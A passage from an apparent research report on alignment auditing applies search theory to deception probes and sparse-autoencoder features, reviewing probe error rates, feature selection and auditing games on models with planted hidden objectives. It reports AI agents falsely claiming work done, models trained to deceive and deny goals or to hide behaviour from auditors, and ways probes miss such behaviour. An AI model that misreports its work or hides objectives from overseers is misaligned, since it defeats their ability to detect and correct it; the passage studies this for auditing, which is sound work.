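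Dobbie solved a case with two boxes and one false target by combining this kind of backward calculation, known as dynamic programming, with other methods. According to McCray, the solution has several contingencies and cut-off times, and by 2017 nobody had published a solution to any other adaptive problem of this type. Dobbie's 1973 paper *Some Search Problems with False Contacts* calls the quantity to optimise "difficult to write and more difficult to solve".

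The difficulty grows quickly with the number of regions. With two boxes and one false target, there are three possible records: nothing found, the false target found in box 1, or the false target found in box 2. With ten regions and ten identical false targets, there are 184,756 possible records of how many the search has found in each region. The planner would have to consider each record with every possible division of the hours already spent.

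Semi-adaptive plans avoid most of this work. They also suit underwater vehicles, which usually follow a programmed route until their ship recovers them, so the searchers can only replan between trips. An auditor who runs a probe over a large batch of text overnight is in a similar position.

### When finding one false target changes nothing

Dobbie noted that searchers have no reason to change the plan based on the number of false targets already found only when the total number of false targets follows a *Poisson distribution*, which describes the count of independent events that occur at a known average rate.

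To see why, let P(n) be the probability that n false targets remain. The more that remain, the more likely the searcher is to find one in the next moment. If the searcher finds one, the probability that n are left is therefore proportional to (n + 1)P(n + 1), because n + 1 must have been there before. The discovery leaves the distribution unchanged only if, for some constant m and every n,

(n + 1)P(n + 1) = mP(n).

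Starting from n = 0, this gives P(1) = mP(0), P(2) = m²P(0)/2, and in general P(n) = mⁿP(0)/n!, which is the Poisson distribution with mean m.

If the searcher instead knows that there are exactly three false targets, finding one leaves two. In a third case, the searcher doesn't know how cluttered the area is. In the invented example below, the expected total is three in every column, and the search has gone far enough to detect each false target with probability 0.5. In the last column, the total is Poisson with a mean of either one or five, which the searcher considers equally likely at the start.

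| False targets found | Expected number left: exactly three in total | Expected number left: Poisson, mean three | Expected number left: Poisson, mean one or five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

Each false target found means that less clutter remains if the searcher knows the total, but if the rate is unknown, it suggests that more remains than expected, because it is evidence that the area is cluttered. Auditors will usually face an unknown rate, since they rarely know how many harmless features a probe will pick up. Dobbie's report argues that the Poisson distribution is the one to expect under conditions of least "information", but even then the searcher needs to know its mean.

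The expected number left also depends on where the searcher has looked and how thoroughly. Dobbie warned that the effort applied almost always differs from the effort planned, often by a lot, so the searcher must record the effort actually applied. In an audit, this means recording how much text of each kind the probe has processed. If the probe produces ten false contacts in 100 passages about medicine and none in five passages about exams, five passages are too few to show that text about exams is free of clutter.

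### What replanning gained in simulations

Stone compared semi-adaptive and non-adaptive plans in a 1973 simulation in which searchers investigated every contact until they identified it. McCray reports that replanning improved the mean time to find the target by up to 30 per cent. The gain was greatest when there were few false targets and each took a lot of effort to investigate. This makes sense if the number of false targets is fixed, because finding one removes half of them when there are two but only 2 per cent when there are 50. The gain was smaller when the prior concentrated the probability in a few cells.

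In McCray's simulations, the target lay on a square of sea floor with an average of about ten pieces of unrelated clutter, spread evenly, and seven pieces of debris from the same crash, spread over an elliptical field. The searcher had 200 units of time, and identifying a false target took 16 units on average, so identifying all 17 would have taken about 272.

A fixed plan found the target in 51 per cent of searches. Dividing the search time into 16 trips and replanning after each one raised this to 68 per cent. A plan that also used the pattern of false targets to estimate the target's location found it in 80 per cent.

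That last plan fits a map of contact density to the contacts found so far. The map has a constant background and one elliptical peak, whose position, size, angle and height can all vary. If g(x) is the density at point x, B(x) is the chance that the search so far would have detected an object there, and the contacts are at points xᵢ, the best map maximises

Σ log(g(xᵢ)B(xᵢ)) − ∫ g(x)B(x) dx.

Including B(x) gives more weight to contacts in thinly searched areas. In one example, the searcher had put ten times as much effort into the left half of the area as into the right, so five contacts on the right could be worth 50 on the left. The plan then treats the peak as a map of the target's probable location and combines it with the original prior, giving the new map more weight as the search covers more of the area.

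The extra 12 percentage points depend on the assumption that the target lies where false targets cluster. This assumption is reasonable for a flight recorder among other pieces of an aircraft, and the simulation made it true by placing the target and the debris with the same ellipse. The result measures how much the assumption helps when it is correct. When the debris field contained less than one piece on average, using the pattern gave a slightly lower success rate than replanning alone, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.22). Using the pattern also made no visible difference when searchers had to investigate every contact until they identified it.

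A searcher may also find a cluster where none exists. McCray generated 500 patterns of evenly spread clutter and fitted the same map to each. In 23 per cent of them, the fit favoured a cluster by at least 6 units of log-likelihood. Under a standard approximation, chance should produce a margin that large only about 6 per cent of the time. The test's false-alarm rate was therefore 23 per cent. McCray calls the remaining 77 per cent the test's statistical power, but power is the chance of detecting a real cluster, and these patterns contained none.

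The formula for combining the maps would have provided little protection, because with a margin of 6 it gives the cluster 95 per cent of the weight it would give a cluster that was certain. McCray also tried a fuller Bayesian calculation, but computing one map took 24 hours on 35 processor cores. When the prior and the contacts pointed to different places, that method tended to put most of the probability between them, where there might be no reason to expect the target.

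### Estimating the instrument's performance during the search

A searcher can also use the responses to learn how well the instrument works. Richardson simulated a submarine patrolling among fixed sensors that reported once a day. Each sensor within range detected the submarine with probability 0.8, and every sensor also raised a false alarm with probability 0.3. The searcher knew neither figure and began by assuming the detection probability was equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.7.

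The computer generated 500 possible histories, each with a route for the submarine and a value for the detection probability. After each day's reports, it multiplied the weight of each history by the probability of those reports if that history were true. After four days, the weighted average of the detection probability had risen to 0.77, and confidence in the correct one of the three patrol patterns had risen from 33 to 95 per cent.

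On the second day, confidence in the correct pattern fell to 4 per cent, because the other two patrol routes produced many false alarms and one of the two sensors near the submarine missed it. The two cells next to the submarine held only 3 per cent of the probability, compared with 22 per cent if the searcher had ignored the sensors. Two days later, the cells next to it held 97 per cent. A searcher who replanned on the second day would have moved effort away from the submarine, so it can be wise to keep some effort in places that recent results have made less likely.

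In another run, no submarine entered the area, so every response was false, yet the estimated detection probability was 0.83. An estimate was still possible because Richardson assumed that the false-alarm probability equals the detection probability raised to a known, fixed power. A curve of this kind through the true values gives a false-alarm probability of 0.15 at a detection probability of 0.7, and 0.57 at 0.9. A false-alarm rate near 0.3 therefore implies a detection probability near 0.8.

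Treating more false contacts as a sign of a higher detection rate makes sense if the searcher is unsure only of the operator's threshold for reporting a response. It can be badly wrong if the searcher is unsure how good the instrument is. An auditor who made this assumption about a poor probe would conclude that the more harmless text the probe flagged, the better it was at detecting deception.

Estimating the two probabilities separately is safer. The auditor can mix passages known to be deceptive into the material and count how many the probe flags. In an invented example, the probe flags 45 of 60 known deceptive passages and 24 of 400 harmless ones. This gives a p of about 75 per cent (standard error 6 points) and a q of about 6 per cent (standard error 1 point). The estimate of p will be too high if the hidden objective is harder to detect than the known examples.

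Both figures may also differ between kinds of text. *Toward Real-Time Planning for Robotic Search* (2018) addresses a similar problem for robots, whose sensors work better in some places than others, when the local conditions are uncertain. An auditor could estimate q separately for fiction, code and conversation, although each estimate would then rest on fewer examples.

Retraining the probe on the passages it wrongly flagged may lower q, but the retrained probe is a new instrument. Dobbie asked when a searcher can treat successive searches as trials of the same kind and combine their probabilities directly. He pointed out that a false contact can make the searches before and after it incompatible. After retraining, the auditor should run the new probe on the old text as well, which takes little compute if the activations were saved.

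### A poor probe or a nearby objective

A run of false contacts can support opposite decisions. In the earlier two-layer example, the auditor started with layer B because its probe rarely fired on harmless text. Suppose B then produces several false contacts, and the auditor raises the estimate of B's false-alarm probability from 0.05 to 0.3. B's score falls from 0.12 to 0.045, below A's 0.057, so the auditor moves to A.

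Suppose the auditor takes the same false contacts as a sign that the objective is nearby, as McCray's searcher did with debris. If this doubles the probability that the objective is in B to 60 per cent, the probability that it is in A falls to about 29 per cent. Even with B's higher false-alarm probability, B then scores 0.09 and A scores 0.033, so the auditor stays in B.

The auditor cannot tell from clustering alone which reading is right. If the false contacts concern one subject, the probe may be bad at that subject. For example, a probe trained on short factual lies might fire on any story with an unreliable narrator. The auditor can check this by running the probe on labelled harmless passages about the same subject, from a source unrelated to the model's fine-tuning.

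A more direct test is to run the same passages through the model as it was before fine-tuning. Suppose the probe flags 30 of 500 passages about exams in the current model. If it flags 28 in the earlier model, fine-tuning probably did not cause these contacts. If it flags five, something about the model's treatment of exams has changed. That could be a trace of a hidden objective or a harmless result of training the model to help students. The test also assumes that the probe works equally well on both versions. If they represent the same concept differently, that could produce a similar drop.

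A model fine-tuned on similar material without the suspected cause of the objective would be a better comparison, but auditors will rarely have one. They could test McCray's assumption on models with planted objectives by measuring whether false contacts are more common in features related to the objective than in others. Without such evidence, it is risky to raise a layer's probability much because of its false contacts.

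Even if the assumption is unproven, the subject of a dismissed contact can be a useful lead. McCray points out that real searchers would welcome any piece of the wreckage, because it would lead them to the crash site. If several dismissed features concern what examiners like to hear, the auditor can write the next test prompts on that subject.

### Features that split and overlap

These estimates become less reliable if several contacts have the same cause. An autoencoder with more features may split a feature for deception into separate ones for fictional lies, scams and bluffing in games. Features can also overlap, so that one passage activates several. Learned features are therefore not generally independent contacts the way rocks scattered over the sea floor might be.

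Treating contacts from near-copies of the same feature as independent exaggerates the evidence. In the example of 1,000 regions, a second independent contact raised the probability from 4.3 to 67 per cent, but a second contact from a near-copy would leave it close to 4.3 per cent.

Splitting also breaks the Poisson assumption. Suppose independent causes arise at an average of 0.8 per batch of text, and each activates five features. The number of contacts per batch then has a mean of four and a variance of 20, whereas a Poisson count with the same mean would have a variance of four. If the variance is much larger than the mean, an auditor should suspect shared causes, or clutter that differs from batch to batch. An auditor could also mistake five fragments of one feature for a cluster of related traces around an objective.

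The auditor can reduce these problems by grouping features that are active on the same passages before counting contacts. This may also save time. If 20 contacts fall into four groups and each full investigation takes four hours, investigating one contact from each group takes 16 hours instead of 80. A half-hour check of each of the other 16 contacts would bring the total to 24 hours.

Those shorter checks matter because features in the same group can still respond to different things. One fragment of a deception feature may respond only to fiction while another is active when the model itself deceives, and an auditor who dismissed the whole group after investigating the first would miss the second. Grouping can also hide real evidence, because separate traces of one objective may be active on the same passages. The auditor should count groups when estimating the false-alarm rate, but keep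 a separate record for each feature and reopen a group if one member behaves differently on new text.

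## How often probes and learned features give false hits

An auditor needs values for p and q before planning a search. Machine-learning papers call p the *true-positive rate* or *recall* and q the *false-positive rate*. Researchers have published both rates for many probes, but mostly measured on test sets, collections of text where they already know which examples are harmless.

### Measured rates

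In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, under pressures such as limits on how often they could query a service. Some agents reported work they had not done. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota while clearing out a mailbox, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. A judge model compared each report with the record of the agent's actions and labelled the misleading ones. Zhang and colleagues then replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a linear probe on its activations to pick out runs with explicit false claims. The probe therefore measures GLM's activations as it processes another model's false report, and these may be easier or harder to classify than the activations of the model that wrote it.

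In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) probed the model that gives the answer. They trained their probes on up to 152,980 transcripts from a dataset in which half the transcripts contain a false statement that contradicts information the model should have. For one test, they fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about computer chips by steering users towards renting from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and to deny having this goal. The fine-tuned model does this only when its standing instructions describe the user as an enterprise customer, and it behaves like the original model with users on the free plan.

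Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, as reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The probes are not meant to detect deception, but the work informed probes that Google has deployed, and the tests cover several kinds of harmless text.

| Study | Target | Harmless text | Threshold | p | q |
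|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Runs with false claims | Neutral turns (single steps of a run) | Strict | 19% | 1% |
| | | | Middle | 57% | 2% |
| | | | Loose | 100% | 5% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | False denials to enterprise customers | Honest denials | Set for q of 2% | 94% | 2% |
| | Denials of the same goal to free users | Honest denials | Set for q of 2% | 2% | 2% |
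| Kramár and colleagues | Short attack requests | Ordinary short prompts | The same for all text | 91% | 0.7% |
| | Attacks disguised as stories | Questions about security | The same for all text | 58% | 6.7% |
| | Attacks built up over a conversation | Conversations about security | The same for all text | 74% | 11.5% |

In the two deception studies, the researchers chose thresholds to produce particular values of q. Kramár and colleagues fixed one threshold on separate data and then measured how it performed on new text, which is closer to what an auditor does.

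The values of p are uncertain too. The 19 per cent from Zhang and colleagues comes from 7 of 37 runs, which is compatible with a true p of about 9 to 34 per cent.

In the Bird Labs model, p falls sharply when only the user's plan changes. A contact multiplies the odds by p/q, which is 47 for enterprise customers and 1 for free users, so a contact with free users gives the auditor no evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that with free users the model may in some sense not believe it has the goal, in which case its denial isn't a lie. But an auditor who posed only as a free user would almost always have missed the goal, even though the probe detects 94 per cent of the denials elsewhere.

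### Why a high AUROC is not enough

Papers often summarise a probe's performance by its *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The probe from Zhang and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.979, yet at the strict threshold it missed four out of five deceptive runs.

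AUROC summarises a probe's performance across all thresholds, including those with too many false alarms to be usable, so two probes with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a usable threshold. In an invented example, probe A scores 90 per cent of deceptive texts above every harmless one and scatters the other 10 per cent at random among the harmless texts. Probe B scores every deceptive text above 90 per cent of the harmless ones, but cannot tell deceptive texts from the remaining 10 per cent, which might be stories about liars. Both have an AUROC of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95. At a false-alarm rate q of 1 per cent, A detects about 90 per cent of the deceptive texts and B detects about 10 per cent.

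An auditor planning a search needs p and q at the threshold they will use. If a paper gives only the AUROC, the auditor can't recover p and q, although an AUROC near 0.5 is reason enough to reject a probe.

### Harmless text that resembles the target

In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, harmless conversations about security set off the probe 16 times as often as ordinary prompts did. The researchers deliberately accepted some of this difference because they wanted almost no ordinary users to trigger the probe. When choosing the threshold, they gave false alarms on ordinary prompts 25 times the weight of false alarms on harmless questions about security.

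A deception probe can have the same problem. It learns whatever separates the deceptive from the honest examples in its training data, which may include role-play, secrets or talk of lying. These are rare in ordinary chat, so if the auditor sets the threshold there, the measured q will be low. The audit will contain far more of them, because auditors write role-plays, put the model under pressure and ask it about deception. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a similar problem with detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Curated prompts can differ substantially from what users type, so a threshold set on curated prompts may give a very different q in real use.

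Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two deception probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) for false positives. They wrote prompts that lead a model to say false things without trying to mislead anyone. Some asked for sarcasm or for wrong answers as a game, some assigned a character such as a medieval peasant, and others asked the model to recite or translate a deceptive line. The probes often had high false-positive rates on this material.

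von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the cause. They had three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther. Several older probes separated the true answers from the false ones well, but they could have done so by responding to the instruction to play a character. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character instruction. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of one probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and that of another from 0.90 to 0.33. At 0.33, the probe rates the true answer as more suspicious two times out of three.

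One explanation is that the probes partly detect disobedience. In another test, the model had to give the answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer broke this rule by using round brackets, and the wrong answer followed it. All but one of the older probes scored below 0.5 on Llama. Adding training examples with instructions to answer wrongly produced a probe that scored 0.98 even with the shared character instruction, so better training data can remove a known confusion, though unknown ones may remain. On Gemma 4 31B, an older probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for specific confusions but only 0.17 with the shared instruction.

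The two studies define false positives differently. Gupta and colleagues label a medieval peasant's false statements honest, because the character doesn't know they are false. von Klinski and colleagues label a medieval physician's false statements lies, because they contradict what the model says as an assistant. A probe that responds to both characters would therefore score worse in the first study and better in the second. For an auditor looking for a hidden objective, both responses are false contacts, since the model is only playing the part it was given.

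Examples are even harder to label for the kind of deception that worries auditors most, where a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label this way. In one existing test, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but surrounded it with stage directions about its posture and voice, as if writing fiction. If a probe fires on that answer, it is unclear whether to count a detection or a false alarm. In another case, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model. The researchers found it so hard to get Gemini to drop this claim that they think the prompt may have changed what the model believes, in which case it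 was mistaken rather than lying when it said it was Qwen.

### From a rate to a number of contacts

A q of 1 per cent produces 1,000 false contacts over 100,000 harmless responses. Investigating them at four hours each would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's working time.

When an audit covers several kinds of text, the auditor should multiply the number of responses of each kind by the false-contact rate for that kind. Suppose an audit covers 90,000 ordinary responses, 8,000 responses to questions on a sensitive subject and 2,000 from long conversations about that subject. If the rates matched those of Kramár and colleagues (0.7, 6.7 and 11.5 per cent), these groups would produce about 630, 536 and 230 false contacts. The two sensitive groups would make up a tenth of the responses but account for 55 per cent of the false contacts. Applying the ordinary rate to all 100,000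 responses would give an estimate of 700 false contacts instead of about 1,400.

The unit also has to match what the auditor counts. Zhang and colleagues measured q per turn and p per run, and runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently in 1 per cent of turns, 15 per cent of honest runs would contain at least one. Their AUROC suggests a lower figure. Let f be the share of honest runs that score above the threshold. The share of deceptive runs that score below it is 1 − p, and any pair made up of one run from each group is in the wrong order, so

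f(1 − p) ≤ 1 − AUROC.

With p = 0.189 and an AUROC of 0.979, f is at most 2.6 per cent. So the false alarms must be bunched in a few runs, unless the turns used to set the threshold differed from those in the test. Bunching helps an auditor who can investigate all the alarms in a run together.

Longer texts also produce more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues tried a probe that scores a prompt by its most suspicious tokens. It flagged 1.1 per cent of ordinary short prompts but 82 per cent of ordinary prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Each token can trigger a false alarm, so even if the chance per token were one in a million, 59 per cent of prompts of that length would be flagged. The probe they selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens before taking the highest average, and it flagged 1.2 per cent of the long prompts.

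Faster scanning, which saved some time in the earlier examples, saves almost none at these volumes. If scanning the 100,000 responses takes ten hours and q is 1 per cent, ν is 100 false contacts per hour. With τ = 4 hours, each hour of scanning creates 400 hours of investigation. The auditor can improve the search only by raising the ratio of real to false contacts or by investigating faster.

An auditor with 100 hours to investigate has time for 25 such contacts, so q can be at most 0.025 per cent over 100,000 responses. Most test sets are too small to establish a rate that low. If a probe raises no false alarms on n harmless texts, q could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Zhang and colleagues had 295 runs without false claims, enough to show at best that q is below about 1 per cent. Showing that it is below 0.025 per cent would take 12,000 harmless texts without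 a false alarm.

Labelling errors also limit how low a q can be measured. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74 per cent of the labels in their training data are wrong. On a test set with the same share of errors, a perfect probe would appear to have a q of roughly 0.7 per cent, about 30 times the rate this auditor needs.

### Testing thousands of features at once

The same arithmetic applies to learned features, except that the auditor tests features instead of responses. Suppose an auditor compares the activity of 32,768 features on deceptive and honest texts, using a test that a feature unrelated to deception passes 1 per cent of the time. About 328 features would pass even if none were related to deception. Statisticians call this the problem of *multiple comparisons*.

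With 100 texts, the strongest accidental correlation among 32,768 unrelated features would be about 0.4, which can look impressive. With 4,096 texts it would be only about 0.07, but about 328 features would still pass the test, because the correlation needed to pass shrinks as the sample grows. More text therefore helps distinguish accidental matches from strong effects, but not from weak ones.

The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false finding below 5 per cent, each feature would have to pass a test that a meaningless feature passes 1.5 times in a million. Such a strict test may reject real features with modest effects. Researchers who can tolerate some false findings often control the *false discovery rate* instead, which is the average share of findings that are false.

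Passing such a test still doesn't establish what a feature represents. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a feature's description as weak if it consists only of selected passages where the feature is active, and as moderate if the description also predicts activity on new positive and negative examples. An auditor can use these new examples to calculate error rates for the description, by counting how often the feature is active on passages that don't fit it and how often the feature is inactive on passages that do.

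### Choosing features with decoys

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a statistical method called *knockoffs* to control the false discovery rate. The method gives every feature a decoy, made of artificial activity values that resemble the feature's own but contain no extra information about the label. It keeps only the features that predict the label clearly better than their decoys.

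The experiment used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features trained on one layer of Pythia-70M. Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active features, because the method estimates how every feature varies with every other, which requires more sentences than features.

Let X be the table of feature activity with each feature's average subtracted, and Σ its covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. Enkhbayar built the table of decoys as

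X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + E,

where I is the identity matrix, S is a small positive number s times I, and E is random normal noise with covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S. The formula never uses the labels. It gives the decoys the same covariances with one another as the real features have. Each decoy also has the same covariance with every other real feature as its original does, and differs only in being less closely tied to its own original, by the amount s.

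A logistic regression then predicted the sentiment of each sentence from all 1,024 columns, real and decoy, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. Each feature's score W is the size of its own weight minus the size of its decoy's weight. If a feature adds nothing to what the others reveal about sentiment, it and its decoy are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many meaningless features have W at or above t. For a target of 10 per cent, the method chooses the smallest t for which

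(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment and three quarters do not. The second part doesn't follow, because the method limits false findings but not misses. A rejected feature may be meaningless, or its effect may be too weak to score higher than its decoy. Enkhbayar also treats the features with the most negative scores as actively misleading, but about half of the nonzero scores from meaningless features should be negative.

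### What controlling the false discovery rate guarantees

A 10 per cent guarantee limits the average share of false findings over many repetitions of the whole procedure, and the share in any one list can be higher or lower. If nine audits each produced a list with no false features and a tenth produced a list with only false ones, the average would still be 10 per cent. Enkhbayar makes a common mistake in saying that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives".

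The difference is greatest when there is nothing to find. Every non-empty list is then entirely false, and an empty list counts as zero per cent false. Keeping the average false share below 10 per cent therefore means returning a non-empty list at most 10 per cent of the time. In an invented example, auditors examine 1,000 models, of which 100 have a hidden objective, and the method always returns a list for those 100. It may also return one for up to 90 of the 900 clean models. Up to 47 per cent of the lists would then contain no real finding, even though the method meets the 10 per cent limit for every model.

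Because the formula for t adds 1 to the numerator, it also sets a minimum list length, which is ten features for a target of 10 per cent. If a hidden objective shows up in just three features, the method must either return nothing or add at least seven others. It could return a list of three only if the auditor accepted a target of 33 per cent.

The guarantee also depends on realistic decoys. Enkhbayar's construction assumes that feature activity is normally distributed, but features in a sparse autoencoder are usually exactly zero on most text. The feature with the third-highest score was active on only 5 per cent of the sentences, while a decoy made partly of normal noise would hardly ever be zero. A meaningless feature and its decoy might then not be interchangeable, so the true false discovery rate could be above or below 10 per cent.

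Even with perfect decoys, the method protects mainly against noise contacts. If deceptive examples contain more fiction than honest ones, a feature for fiction is associated with the label, so the method would correctly keep it, although it is a false target to the auditor. Features from a randomised network may also be associated with the label through the words alone, so method artefacts can pass too. The method also needs labelled examples, which an auditor doesn't have for an objective nobody has identified. Restricting the test to the most active features, as Enkhbayar did, could remove a feature that is active only on the rare prompts where the objective matters.

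### The model under audit, and the hours per contact

Published values of p and q describe test sets, but the auditor needs values for one particular model and the text used in its audit. The auditor can estimate q roughly without labelling anything. If few responses involve the hidden objective, nearly all contacts are false, so the share of responses flagged is close to q. That share is also an upper limit on q as long as the probe does better than chance. For example, if the probe flags 3 per cent of the audited model's responses, q is at most about 3 per cent.

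Using this figure to set the threshold is risky. If the model pursues its objective in 2 per cent of responses, an auditor who raises the threshold until the probe flags only 0.1 per cent of all responses will discard most of the real contacts along with the false ones. No comparable figure is available for p, because estimating p requires known examples of the behaviour. Planted objectives can supply these examples, but the Bird Labs result shows that p can change from 94 to 2 per cent within one model.

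Researchers have measured investigation time even less. The studies above give error rates for probes but not the hours a person needs to decide whether a contact is real, which every calculation of lost search time requires. The nearest substitute is the cost of having a language model check what a probe flags. Kramár and colleagues estimate that running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model on the same prompt. In the notation of the ordering rule, C is then more than 10,000 times c, so the checks would cost more than the scanning whenever q exceeded 0.01 per cent.

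To reduce costs, Kramár and colleagues used the probe alone when its score was very high or very low, and sent only the roughly 8 per cent of cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. An auditor could also dismiss cases with very low scores, but acting on a high score without investigation makes sense only if mistakes do little harm, as may be true when the response is to block one prompt.

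The same tests roughly indicate verification sensitivity when a language model investigates by reading text. On its own, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 91 per cent of short attack requests and 79 per cent of those disguised as stories, and it flagged 14 per cent of harmless security questions. These figures cover all prompts, and the ones a probe flags may be harder to judge. A hidden objective is probably harder still to verify, because the text that triggers the probe may contain no visible sign of it.

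## What audits of models with planted behaviours show about wrong leads

An audit depends on both a probe's error rates and how people follow up the leads it produces. An *auditing game*, such as the search for a planted objective that Marks and colleagues organised, tests both. The organisers know what was planted, so they can tell which leads were wrong. However, they have mostly reported how often auditors succeeded, and have said much less about how many wrong leads the auditors followed or how long each one took.

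### One hidden objective and many auditors

Marks and colleagues recruited four teams to search the same model, and three found its hidden objective. Since the teams searched no other model, none could mistakenly report a hidden objective in a model that didn't have one.

People can audit a model with a planted objective only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), AI agents replaced the human teams. Each agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the planted objective in 13 per cent of runs and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent.

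That gain is modest for a large group. Four independent agents, each with a 13 per cent chance of being right, would produce at least one right answer 43 per cent of the time. If many more than four took part, either they shared the same wrong leads or the combining step discarded right answers. Time limits on each lead would help with fixation, but not with a wrong lead that every agent is likely to follow.

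Researchers told a second kind of agent which behaviour to look for, and in 88 per cent of runs it wrote tests that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Testing a specific suspicion therefore worked much more often than forming the right one. The failures mostly involved a few subtle or rare behaviours, and a hidden objective might well be subtle or rare too. A third agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

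Anthropic reported that using interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning the original game. It had developed the agent on that same game, so the result might not apply to other models.

### Fifty-six models and ten guesses

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried a similar agent on 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

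The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then had to make ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. The agent made 16 runs per model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
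| Chat and raw text completion, with the agent writing the openings | About 35% |
| Chat and raw text completion, with a second model writing many openings | 58.0% |
| Chat and summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that use the model's activations helped with only some of the models. When a model had learned the planted behaviour from documents and then had the weaker training against confession, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. When it had learned the behaviour from conversations, the rate was about 34 per cent with or without them. After the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points. Marks and colleagues also trained their model on documents, which may be why interpretability tools did so well in their game.

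Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall but clearly helped with one model, which argued against AI regulation when the conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoders, features about AI governance led the agent to ask about policy, and it found the behaviour in 8 of 16. With two of the prompting tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

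These success rates leave out most of the wrong leads, because a run counts as a success even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. If each successful run contained exactly one right guess, the agent made about 27 wrong guesses for every right one with chat alone, and about 16 with the best tool. The rules inflate both figures by requiring ten guesses even when the agent has only two suspicions. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier. An auditor who had the list of 14 behaviours and named ten at random would succeed 71 per cent of the time, more often than the agent did with any tool.

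Some of the guesses counted as wrong may have described flaws that Llama already had, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove.

### When a tool makes the auditor worse

Steering models towards honesty, using a direction that separates honest from dishonest answers, reduced the agent's success rate by 13 percentage points, which is about 118 fewer successes in 896 runs. Steered models often gave false confessions of misbehaviour, and the agent spent its effort on the differences between steered and unsteered answers. These confessions are artefacts of the method, so repeating the test does not protect against them.

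The search formulas give a rough estimate of how much effort steering wasted. Suppose that steering only used up effort and revealed nothing, and that success grew with effort as 1 − exp(−λt). The agent's success rate would then fall from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent if it lost 42 per cent of its effort. If some behaviours are much easier to find than others, the loss would have to be larger, because the agent would still find the easy ones in less time. This is only an illustration, since steering may also have lowered the success rate by leading the agent to fill its ten guesses with false confessions.

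The summaries of test conversations did harm in a different way. They came from Petri, an automated tool that talks to a model in many invented scenarios. With the summaries, the agent discovered excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them, but it discovered a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. In half of the runs with summaries, the agent used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without them almost never raised.

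A rival explanation is that the tools were good and the agent used them badly. The results for text completion support this. In this technique, the model continues raw text outside the usual conversation format, and may reveal things that it hides as an assistant. In two thirds of the runs where the technique was available, the agent never used it. Success rose to 58 per cent with the same technique when a second model wrote varied openings and ran them all.

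The agent also failed to use good evidence from inside the model. For the model that faked solutions to programming problems, the autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for faked solutions. This was a missed target rather than a false contact, and a better auditor could have avoided it.

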